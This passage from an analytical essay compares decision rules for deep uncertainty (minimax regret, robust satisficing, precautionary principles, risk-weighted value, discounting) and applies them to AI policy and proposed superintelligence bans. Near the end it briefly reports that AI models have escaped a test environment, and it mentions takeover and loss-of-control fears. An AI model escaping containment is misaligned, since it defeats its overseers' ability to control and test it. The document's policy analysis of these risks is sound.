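Simulations produce a large table of results, and somebody still has to choose. One rule for doing so uses regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best available option in a given future. If u(a, s) is the value of option a in future s, then

regret(a, s) = max over all options b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

Under minimax regret, one chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a town must choose between fixing its leaking pipes, which is cheap and does well if rainfall doesn't decline, and recycling its wastewater, which does equally well whether or not rainfall declines. The values here are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

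| | Rain holds up | Long drought | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the leaks | 80 (0) | 30 (20) | 20 |
| Recycle wastewater | 50 (30) | 50 (0) | 30 |

The town should fix the leaks. Under maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, it would choose recycling instead. A councillor then points out that the town could also build a desalination plant, which would be excellent in a drought and a waste of money otherwise.

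| | Rain holds up | Long drought | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the leaks | 80 (0) | 30 (40) | 40 |
| Recycle wastewater | 50 (30) | 50 (20) | 30 |
| Desalinate seawater | 0 (80) | 70 (0) | 80 |

The plant has by far the largest regret, so the town will not build it. But merely considering it raises the best possible result in a drought from 50 to 70. This increases the regret of fixing the leaks, and the town should now recycle its wastewater instead of fixing the leaks, even though the only change was to add an option it will reject.

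Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. On that view, the reversal makes some sense. In a drought, people would ask why the council had not built the plant, and the council could answer them more easily if the town had at least recycled its wastewater. The defence is much weaker if the council mainly wants a good water supply and cares less about avoiding blame.

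### Robust satisficing

Another rule sets a standard for what counts as good enough and favours the option that meets it most widely. In its simplest form, with a threshold t,

score(a) = the share of futures s in which u(a, s) ≥ t

Suppose the town needs a value of at least 40. In the original two-by-two table, fixing the leaks is good enough in one of the two futures and recycling is good enough in both, so the town should recycle. Adding the desalination plant doesn't change those scores.

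Planners can apply the same rule to probabilities. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a drought at 20 percent and another puts it at 90 percent, and the town has no reason to dismiss either estimate. Fixing the leaks has an expected value of 70 by the first estimate and 35 by the second. Recycling has an expected value of 50 by both. If the threshold is 40, recycling is acceptable by both estimates, but fixing the leaks is acceptable only by the first.

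Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, point out that users of Robust Decision Making usually define "good enough" as small regret, which makes the choice depend on the list of options again. If the town accepts any regret up to 30, both original options pass in both futures. Once the plant is on the list, fixing the leaks fails in a drought. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold.

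They also think it suits catastrophes better than regret does. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call this a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it. Yet the regret would be zero, because no available option would have done better.

### Why settle for good enough?

Robust satisficing has no long record of success. As Mogensen and Thorstad note, the methods are new and the policies take decades to show results, so the case for the rule has to rest on whether its principle is convincing.

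The argument for robustness is that the policy that comes out best on a best guess may be terrible on other estimates that the evidence allows. A town that trusts the first expert will fix the leaks, which is a poor choice by the second expert's estimate. The philosopher John Broome's advice to planners facing climate change, to do their best with the probabilities and then maximise expected value, carries this risk. Rules that consider only the most pessimistic estimate, or only the two extremes, also neglect other estimates. If two policies do equally well at the extremes, these rules rank them equally even when one is much better in between.

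This is a reason to consider many estimates, but it does not explain why a planner should look for an acceptable policy rather than the one that is best on the most estimates. The economist Herbert Simon recommended settling for a good enough option to save the time and effort of a longer search. Mogensen and Thorstad do not think his reason applies when the planner already has the options in front of her.

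They find a better reason in the theory of voting. Suppose each probability estimate is a voter, and that combining a carbon tax with subsidies is best on 60 percent of the estimates, while a tax alone is best on 40 percent. The combination wins. But if planners divide it into two versions, with larger and smaller subsidies, and each is best on 30 percent of the estimates, the tax alone wins with 40 percent, although nothing has made it more attractive. If each voter can instead approve every policy that is good enough, most of those who approve one version will presumably approve the other, so the split does no harm. This matters because planners can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

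One objection is that an acceptable policy may be worse in every future than another policy on the list. Planners can avoid this by applying the threshold first and then discarding any policy that another one beats in every future. A more serious objection, which Mogensen and Thorstad raise themselves, is that voting theory includes other methods that need no threshold. Their argument shows that approving is better than naming a single favourite, but some third method may be better than both.

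### Do counts of futures bring probabilities back?

People use these methods because they do not trust anyone's probabilities. But a rule that scores options by the share of futures in which they succeed needs a list of futures, and there are many ways to draw one up.

With the threshold still at 40, desalination and fixing the leaks are each good enough in one of the two futures. Suppose an analyst splits the drought future into one with hot summers and one with mild summers, and each option has the same value in both as it had in the original drought.

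| Futures on the list | Fix the leaks | Desalinate seawater |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, drought | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Rain, hot drought, mild drought | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Hot rainy years, mild rainy years, drought | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Desalination scores best if the analyst splits the drought into several futures, and fixing the leaks scores best if she splits the rainy future instead, even though neither the climate nor the town has changed. The score is in effect the probability of an acceptable result if every future on the list is equally likely. The same assumption can go unnoticed in a large study. For example, the share of the 23,508 Colorado futures in which a plan fails depends partly on how many of the streamflow sequences come from the drier climate models.

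Minimax regret does not have this fault, because duplicating a future cannot change an option's largest regret. But it depends on the list of options people draw up, just as robust satisficing with a fixed threshold depends on their list of futures.

Counting probability estimates instead of futures seems to lead to the same trouble. If the town gives its two experts equal weight and treats the weights as the chances that each is right, it has a single probability of drought, 55 percent, which is the average of 20 and 90 percent. At that probability, fixing the leaks has an expected value of 52.5 and recycling has 50, so the town would have to explain why it does not fix the leaks.

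Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, which is that perhaps no probability estimate in a set is the correct one. Some philosophers hold that when the evidence is incomplete, even a perfectly rational person has only a range of estimates, and that the whole range is the right response to the evidence. If so, an option that is acceptable on most of the range is not necessarily "probably acceptable", because the weights on the estimates are not probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, since supporters of these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct one to find. They also concede that the reply does not work when planners count futures, as they usually do, because exactly one future on a list will happen. Even if the weights are not probabilities, someone still has to choose them.

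A more practical reply is to stop counting and use the simulations only to find out where a policy fails. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) describes an example based on the reservoirs that supply Boston. The planners want at least a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in full in any year. They work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs miss this target, and so divide the possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then need to address only whether the climate will be too dry. The two categories leave out detail, because "too dry" covers both near misses and disasters, and they may not suit other policies.

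The planners can then ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change their choice. In the town's case, if p is the chance of a drought, fixing the leaks is worth 80 − 50p and recycling is worth 50, so recycling is better when p is above 0.6. Dividing the drought into ten kinds makes no difference, because their chances would still have to add up to more than 0.6 for recycling to be better. The Colorado analysts found that if a severe decline in supply was about 30 percent likely, the projects in the study would probably not be enough. This method still uses probabilities, but it does so openly, and people who disagree about the climate can see which single number they need to discuss.

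### Proposals to plan for AI this way

Several authors want to apply these ideas to AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a case of deep uncertainty in which regulators are always short of information. It recommends giving regulators the means to act early and scale up their actions, making rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and setting risk thresholds that account for how complex systems behave.

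People have explored AI futures mainly through games and written scenarios. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Human players can make moves a programmer would not have thought of. But each game follows only one path, so a handful of games is too few to map the conditions in which a policy fails.

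*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* (2026) proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of AI futures and test think tanks' policies in them. It illustrates the need with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might blockade exports, blockade supplies or invade, and the chip factories might keep running, stand idle, fall into Chinese hands or be destroyed by their owners. That makes twelve combinations, without counting differences in how the United States has prepared. The author knew of nobody doing such work for AI governance, so the idea has no results yet.

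A similar study of AI would be harder to carry out than the Colorado study. The Bureau already had a model of the river and a long record of its flow, but nobody has a comparably tested model of how AI companies, governments and AI systems affect one another. The simulated futures would therefore largely reflect the modellers' assumptions. Lempert and colleagues hope that a large enough collection of futures will include one close to what happens, but a danger the modellers have not thought of will probably be missing from all of them, however many the computer generates.

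Signposts would be harder to use as well. According to the proposal, companies and governments may keep developments secret for so long that a signpost leaves no time to prepare. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a government takes fourteen months to respond to a signpost, AI will by then be able to complete tasks four times as long. A speed limit on AI that officials adjust as test results come in would face the same difficulty.

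### Low-regret policies and the most dangerous futures

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress published 23 policies to prepare the United States for AI systems that do AI research themselves. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain how they chose them. Each policy had to

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
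- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
- avoid creating a regulator whose powers somebody is likely to misuse.

The resulting list includes public reporting by AI companies, better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, tighter export controls on chips, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It also includes research into how rival countries could check how each other's AI chips are used. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on this problem. Fist and colleagues warn that without technology for these checks, "pacing" could in practice mean pausing, because governments might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data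 centres down.

"Low-regret" is an informal label here, since the criteria replace a calculation of regret. A policy that meets the third criterion will cause little regret if AI turns out to be fairly safe. To have low regret in the formal sense, it must also come close to the best available option if AI turns out to be very dangerous. Suppose a set of preparations causes a loss of 2 in a safe future and reduces the loss in a dangerous one from 200 to 150, while an early slowdown would have reduced it to 20. The preparations have a regret of 2 in the safe future and 130 in the dangerous one. They are not robust, though they are much better than doing nothing, which has a regret of 180 in the dangerous future.

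Fist and colleagues would answer that preparations make stronger action possible later. They want the testing body to work out in advance which levels of automated AI research would be too risky. If a company crossed such a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This resembles an adaptive plan, but its signposts lack firm triggers, since crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of such a shift and the Institute for Progress does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines now. The Institute also calls the $84 million a "minimum bar", because managing a response to fully automated research would probably take far more.

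Some of the 23 policies could even make a dangerous future worse. The Institute for Progress wants to lengthen America's lead over China, partly by making sure companies can build data centres and get enough electricity, and argues that a longer lead gives the country more time to manage the risks. That is true if American companies use the lead to work on safety, but the policy may leave less time if they use the extra computing power to automate their research faster. Better protection against epidemics may not be enough in the worst futures, but it is hard to see how it would make them worse.

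A robustness study can also show that none of the options considered is enough. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), a draft environmental study, warns that in critically dry futures "even large and unprecedented reductions" in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs. Planners who get such a result need to look for stronger options. For AI, those might include a long slowdown, which a low-regret list would exclude because it would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

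## Taking precautions against catastrophe

Many people who favour an expensive measure such as a long halt to AI development argue that a serious possibility of disaster is reason enough to act if the disaster would be bad enough. Supporters of such measures seldom claim to know that a disaster is coming. The same reasoning underlies the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has shown that the harm is likely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what such rules aim to prevent. Governments disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived it was too late to prevent severe damage.

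### Three versions of the principle

The mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a government facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The government still has to decide what to do.

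In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread Conference. They called for precautions even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and for whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof.

The most demanding version of the precautionary principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein worded it this way in order to attack it.

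In the case of the moth and the prickly pear, under the Rio version, a lack of proof that the moth ate native plants would not be enough reason for an official to approve its release. Under the Wingspread version, the conservationist would have to show that the moth probably didn't eat them. The most demanding version would require the official to forbid the release if there were any chance that it did.

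Supporters of shifting the burden of proof to developers usually want them to meet a lower standard than proving a product perfectly safe, which nobody can do. The shift also gives a company a reason to test its product. If the product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, the company may prefer not to test it.

The economist Alan Randall reduces the precautionary principle to a form with three blanks. If there is evidence stronger than E that an activity threatens harm worse than T, people should use a remedy stronger than R. Steel shows in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* how much depends on what fills the blanks. One version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of such harm, and would then replace the activity if there were a feasible alternative. Chemical regulators already use a rule of this general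 kind. They take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to set the acceptable dose for people.

### Maximin and the conditions for using it

Philosophers who want an exact rule have often turned to maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the 15 is 99 percent likely, which seems absurd.

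The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defends maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls's work on justice:

- nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate of them is very insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes; and
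- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance fits this pattern. A household gives up money it will hardly miss so that a fire cannot ruin it financially. On the last condition, Hopster finds that everyone who writes about the principle seems to agree that fantasies do not justify precautions. They agree much less on how to tell a remote danger from a fantasy.

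The conditions exclude more cases than they may seem to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. People can add iron acetate, which will harm animals that drink there, or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover by itself, or it will die in any case. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

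| | Only iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 instead of −17. Minimax regret recommends adding the iron. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice, though many people would call trying to save the lake precautionary. Gardiner can avoid the question because his version of maximin applies only when some option reliably avoids the disaster. Here, even the better of the two worst outcomes is a dead lake, so maximin does not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

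Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, taking it is the right choice under nearly every decision rule, including rules that conflict with maximin in other cases. Gardiner's case therefore gives little guidance on what to do when a precaution requires a large sacrifice or might not work, and most real disputes are about such precautions.

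### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Expensive precautions call for a rule that takes account of their cost. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes one that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify, but still gives good outcomes some. For a choice with two possible outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, her formula is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

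The function r describes a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the better outcome counts for less.

The technology in the discussion of delay had a 0.8 chance of a gain of 100 and a 0.2 chance of a loss of 200, so its expected value was 40. With r(p) = p², its value is −200 + 0.64 × 300 = −8, and the government should reject it if rejection has a value of 0. A government that uses expected value will approve the technology if the chance that it is safe is above 0.67. Buchak's cautious government needs a chance above about 0.82, and a government that uses maximin will never approve it if any chance of the loss remains.

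The loss caused by the precaution also matters. Suppose that rejecting the technology means a certain loss of 30, perhaps because people will die of a disease it would have cured. The cautious government should now approve it, since −8 is better than −30. A government following maximin would still reject it, as it would for any certain loss below 200.

Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable when people choose for themselves. When they choose for others whose attitudes they don't know, she thinks they should take a risk only if every reasonable person would take it. Nobody can ask future people how much climate risk they would accept, so she recommends very cautious policies, even if these require large sacrifices from people alive today. She adds that attitudes to risk matter most in one-off choices, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long series of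 similar gambles.

This seems a better account of precaution than maximin, but it needs probabilities, and under deep uncertainty people do not agree on them. It also gives extra weight to every bad outcome, including those that precautions cause.

### Precautions that create dangers

Sunstein's main objection to the demanding version is that precautions carry risks too. If the official must forbid anything that might harm the environment, she must forbid both releasing the moth and leaving the cactus alone, because the cactus is overrunning the land. The principle then rules out every option, so it can't guide her decision. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the milder versions sensible, though he has also dismissed them as trivial, saying that everybody already accepts them.

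The charge of triviality is easier to answer. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, opponents of regulation have often argued that nobody had conclusively proved the harm. A rule against that argument would have changed some decisions.

Defenders of the precautionary principle have several quick replies to the charge of paralysis. One is that the principle should apply only to dangers supported by a certain amount of evidence. Steel thinks this fails whenever the evidence that the precaution is itself dangerous meets the same threshold. Another reply, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is that a precaution is always against something in particular. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, and the evolution of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason for someone deciding how to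 use antibiotics to ignore resistant bacteria.

Steel argues that precautions should be proportionate, which he defines by two tests. Consistency means that the version of the precautionary principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. To find a suitable version, people choose a safety target and then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle does not recommend against the precaution it calls for. Steel suggests that if no version could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, the principle could not justify the invasion.

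In the cactus case, a rule against every action that might ruin the land is inconsistent, because any method of controlling the cactus might ruin the land in a way nobody has thought of. A rule that requires some evidence of harm still calls for action against the cactus, which is visibly ruining the land. It forbids using the moth only if somebody has evidence against it, and a feeding trial is an inexpensive way to look for some.

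This works well when the evidence is stronger on one side than the other. If the evidence that acting could be catastrophic is as good as the evidence that not acting could be, any standard that rules out one also rules out the other, and people have to compare the probabilities after all.

Sunstein has proposed narrower principles of his own. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) advises regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is to pay for the option of preventing it later, which is the reasoning behind quasi-option value. For catastrophes, it advises special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for these precautions. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from even an unlikely catastrophe is. Politicians tend to put off measures whose costs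 come now and whose benefits come much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. The first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the result, and only the third is a reason to depart from it.

### Can the principle be consistent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that no serious version of the precautionary principle can be a rational decision rule. He proved that the principle contradicts conditions he thought any reasonable set of preferences should meet.

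One of these is an Archimedean condition, which requires roughly that a small enough difference in the risk of disaster can be balanced by a difference in something else. A rule violates this condition if it always prefers the option with the smaller chance of catastrophe and uses other effects only to break ties. Such a rule would forbid a treatment that cures a common disease but raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a trillion. Anyone who thinks a large enough benefit could outweigh so small a risk cannot accept the rule.

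In *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, Boyer (2017) rejects three of Peterson's premises. He argues that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough, that the Archimedean condition fails if people cannot compare some harms with others, and that Peterson's wording does not capture the principle. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) replies that he can answer each objection. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends the impossibility result to outcomes that people cannot compare, which weakens Boyer's second objection.

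Randall instead objects that Peterson assumes people can list all the outcomes, rank them and say which are more likely, whereas the principle is for situations in which they cannot. This objection explains why people might want some other rule, but it does not show that the principle is consistent.

The proof is strongest against versions of the precautionary principle that give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. Buchak's rule does not, since it always allows a large enough gain to outweigh a small enough risk. Many defenders also deny that the principle is a complete decision rule. They see it as an obligation that laws and policies have to spell out, like the obligation to protect public health.

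### False alarms and missed warnings

Critics also fear that the principle would stop progress. New technologies usually improve by trial and error, and many inventions that made life safer exist only because somebody took a risk. How serious this objection is depends on how often precautions prove mistaken, compared with how often people ignore a correct warning.

The European Environment Agency collected cases of ignored warnings in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The second volume includes a review of 88 alleged false alarms, and the reviewers judged only four to have been false alarms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also examined alleged cases of excessive precaution and found that in many of them governments had not regulated anything. Where they had, the measures were mostly narrow, did little damage and were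 fairly easy to reverse. One example was a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin.

Steel thinks delay is more likely than excessive precaution because the people who gain from a risky activity tend to be influential and to gain soon, while the harm is uncertain or falls on people who are far away or not yet born. He sees the precautionary principle as a correction for this bias.

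But some of the damage that precautions do is hard to see. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. Nobody can identify a particular person whom the shutdown killed, so a review of famous false alarms could easily miss a case like this. It could also miss a medicine that nobody developed because the rules were too strict.

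The historical record is therefore good evidence that governments have often acted too late, but weaker evidence that they rarely do too much. Most of the precautions in it, such as warning labels, required little sacrifice and could be reversed, so they are a poor guide to what would be lost by stopping AI development for a decade.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, criticizes the European Union's AI Act, which sorts applications by their expected risk and requires testing and approval for the riskiest. The paper argues that such rules, which grew out of the precautionary principle, suit older AI systems better than large language models, and that governments should regulate particular uses case by case. Regulating case by case is a reasonable way to deal with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it is less useful against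 a system that could do serious harm while its developers are still testing it.

### How unlikely must an AI disaster be?

The worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price (2023) summarizes this rule in the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* and complains that prominent critics of worries about AI overlook it. His example is the journal *Nature*, which in 2023 dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering narratives". He argues that its editors would have needed to be extremely confident that the worry was mistaken to set it aside responsibly, and that they had no body of expertise that could justify such confidence.

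Institutions already differ in which errors they accept. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated it at nearer 1 in 100.

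Price bases a safety standard for AI on commercial aviation. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in 12 million flights. He rounds this to one in 10 million and suggests it as a very crude upper limit on the risk to the whole species that people should accept from AI.

Price's argument is a convincing reason to take the danger seriously, but his standard for acceptable risk is much too strict to guide a choice. On Carlsmith's assumptions, a year's delay in building safe superintelligence leaves civilisation exposed to a 0.1 percent risk of other catastrophes. That is 10,000 times the risk that Price would accept, so his standard would rule out delay as well as haste, and people would still have to ask which carries less risk.

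It is also unclear what the equivalent of a flight should be for AI. The limit might apply to each new model, to each year of development or to AI as a whole. The philosopher Vredenburgh, drawing on earlier work by Johanna Thoma, argues that this problem affects any use of the precautionary principle for AI. Suppose each of 100 new models adds a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, and the principle calls for a ban at 1 percent. Together the models carry a risk of about 9.5 percent, but a regulator who considers them one at a time will approve them all. A regulator who considers the whole series will stop it, and the principle does not determine which regulator is right. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the wider view, given how they have handled climate change.

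In this example it seems clear that somebody should consider the whole series, because a catastrophe is equally bad whichever model causes it. It is harder to turn a limit on total risk into a decision about the next model. A regulator could set a budget for the risk from all models and make developers compete for shares of it, but this would require estimating very small probabilities, which nobody can yet do with confidence.

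Catastrophe might also come without any single dangerous model. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI, such as misinformation, cyberattacks and job losses, gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse.

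Vredenburgh compares this with a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as they could borrow from one another when they ran short, individual failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until it was close to collapse. People who expect a serious accident to turn the public against dangerous AI may therefore wait for a warning that never comes. She recommends monitoring how well society could withstand shocks, much as central banks now run stress tests on banks. A ban on superintelligence would do little to reduce this danger, because widespread use of much weaker systems could cause the damage.

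Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds to relying on accidents. A regulator who left safety rules lax in the hope that an accident would build support for a ban would be using the victims as a mere means of protecting everyone else.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in two countries introduced bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the bills with growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

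The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, adds that the bill would require the United States to seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

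The British bill, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it and pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should act before there is another warning shot. This amounts to a strong precautionary principle, which combines an enormous harm, a low standard of evidence and the most powerful remedy available.

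Gardiner's conditions help to show where people disagree about a permanent ban on superintelligence. Few would deny that the probabilities are unreliable or that human extinction is unacceptable. But opponents of a ban do not accept that people should care little about the gains they would give up. If safe superintelligence could prevent most deaths, as Carlsmith's calculation assumes, a permanent ban would forgo an enormous benefit.

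Opponents can also deny that a ban guarantees an acceptable minimum. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls prohibition "a sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control, which could be true if every country obeyed the ban. But if one country stops and another builds an uncontrollable system anyway, the worst outcome is about as bad as it would be without the ban, and maximin gives hardly any reason to choose the ban. Campaigners therefore need a treaty as well as national laws. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that a treaty is possible because no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

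Steel's consistency test raises a related problem for a ban on superintelligence. If a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban, then the possibility that worries Amodei, that authoritarian states might build superintelligence first, is enough to rule one out. Supporters of a ban have to use a higher standard of evidence and argue that the danger from building superintelligence meets it while the danger from a ban does not. They may be right, but making that argument requires them to compare the two risks, as their opponents want.

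The effects of a ban also depend on its wording. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That is far below what most people mean by the term. A low threshold leaves a margin of safety, but it also forbids many systems that might be useful and fairly safe, which makes the ban harder to defend as the least burdensome precaution that would work.

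By late 2025, tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. The Marketing AI Institute reports that he thought such a ban would require an approved institution to build it, which would concentrate the technology in the hands of governments that already have armies and police forces.

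Medicine suggests part of an answer. Drug companies must show that a drug is safe enough before they sell it, but they may make it first and test it in stages, starting in the laboratory. AI developers could likewise build somewhat stronger systems one at a time, studying each before building the next. The comparison is weakest at the last stage, because an untested drug can't leave its container by itself, while OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment.

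Randall thinks a good remedy should produce evidence as well as protection, so that people can tighten or relax it as they learn. The pause in the American bill could produce evidence if the new department used the time to test systems. The permanent ban would stay in force unless Congress passed another law to lift it, however strong the evidence of safety became.

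## Discounting later consequences

A precaution usually means giving something up now to prevent a harm that may come much later, so its appeal depends on how much the later harm counts. Economists multiply a later benefit or harm by a discount factor, a weight that is usually between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the date gets further away. At a constant yearly rate r, the weight of something t years away is

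discount factor = e^(−rt)

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a harm a century away counts 0.37 times as much as the same harm today. At 7 percent it counts only 0.0009 times as much, so a government should spend $1 million on preventing it only if it would do more than about $1.1 billion of damage. At a rate that high, hardly anything in the distant future matters, so nobody needs to forecast it. Whether this is a good way to deal with the predictability horizon depends on people's reasons for discounting.

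### Four reasons for giving later effects less weight

One reason for discounting later consequences is impatience, which economists call pure time preference. Most people would rather have a holiday this year than next. Applied to other people's lives at 1 percent a year, impatience makes one death today count for as much as 148 deaths 500 years from now. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Kenneth Arrow later defended some impatience, arguing that without it, people alive today might have to save most of their income for the endless generations after them. His argument is a good reason to limit what one generation owes the others, but a weaker reason to think that a death matters less because it happens later.

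Another reason is that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra $100 will do them less good. The Ramsey rule combines this with impatience:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is the rate of impatience, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The same γ measured aversion to risk in the discussion of pollution. When γ is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich.

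Economists have disagreed about these numbers. In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent for ρ, 1 for γ and 1.3 percent for growth, which gives a rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus preferred 1.5 percent for ρ, 2 for γ and about 2 percent for growth, which gives 5.5 percent. To prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now, a government should be willing to spend about $247 billion at Stern's rate and $4 billion at Nordhaus's.

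The wealth term, γg, applies to money and not to lives, and it is positive only while growth continues. If a slow catastrophe made people 1 percent poorer every year, with γ at 2 and no impatience, r would be −2 percent. The discount factor would be above 1, so a later loss would count for more than the same loss today.

A third reason is that there may be nobody left to benefit. If humanity has a constant yearly chance h of dying out, the probability that anyone is alive after t years is e^(−ht). Multiplying this by the discount factor has the same effect as adding h to the rate:

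r = ρ + h + γg

*Why wait?* (2026) compares discounting in economics, machine learning and biology, and finds that hazards and background growth both add to the discount rate in all three. Biologists who study animals' life histories derive the rate from the chance of dying and the growth of the population, whereas economists usually take it as a given preference. For an animal that may not live until tomorrow, eating its food at once is sensible.

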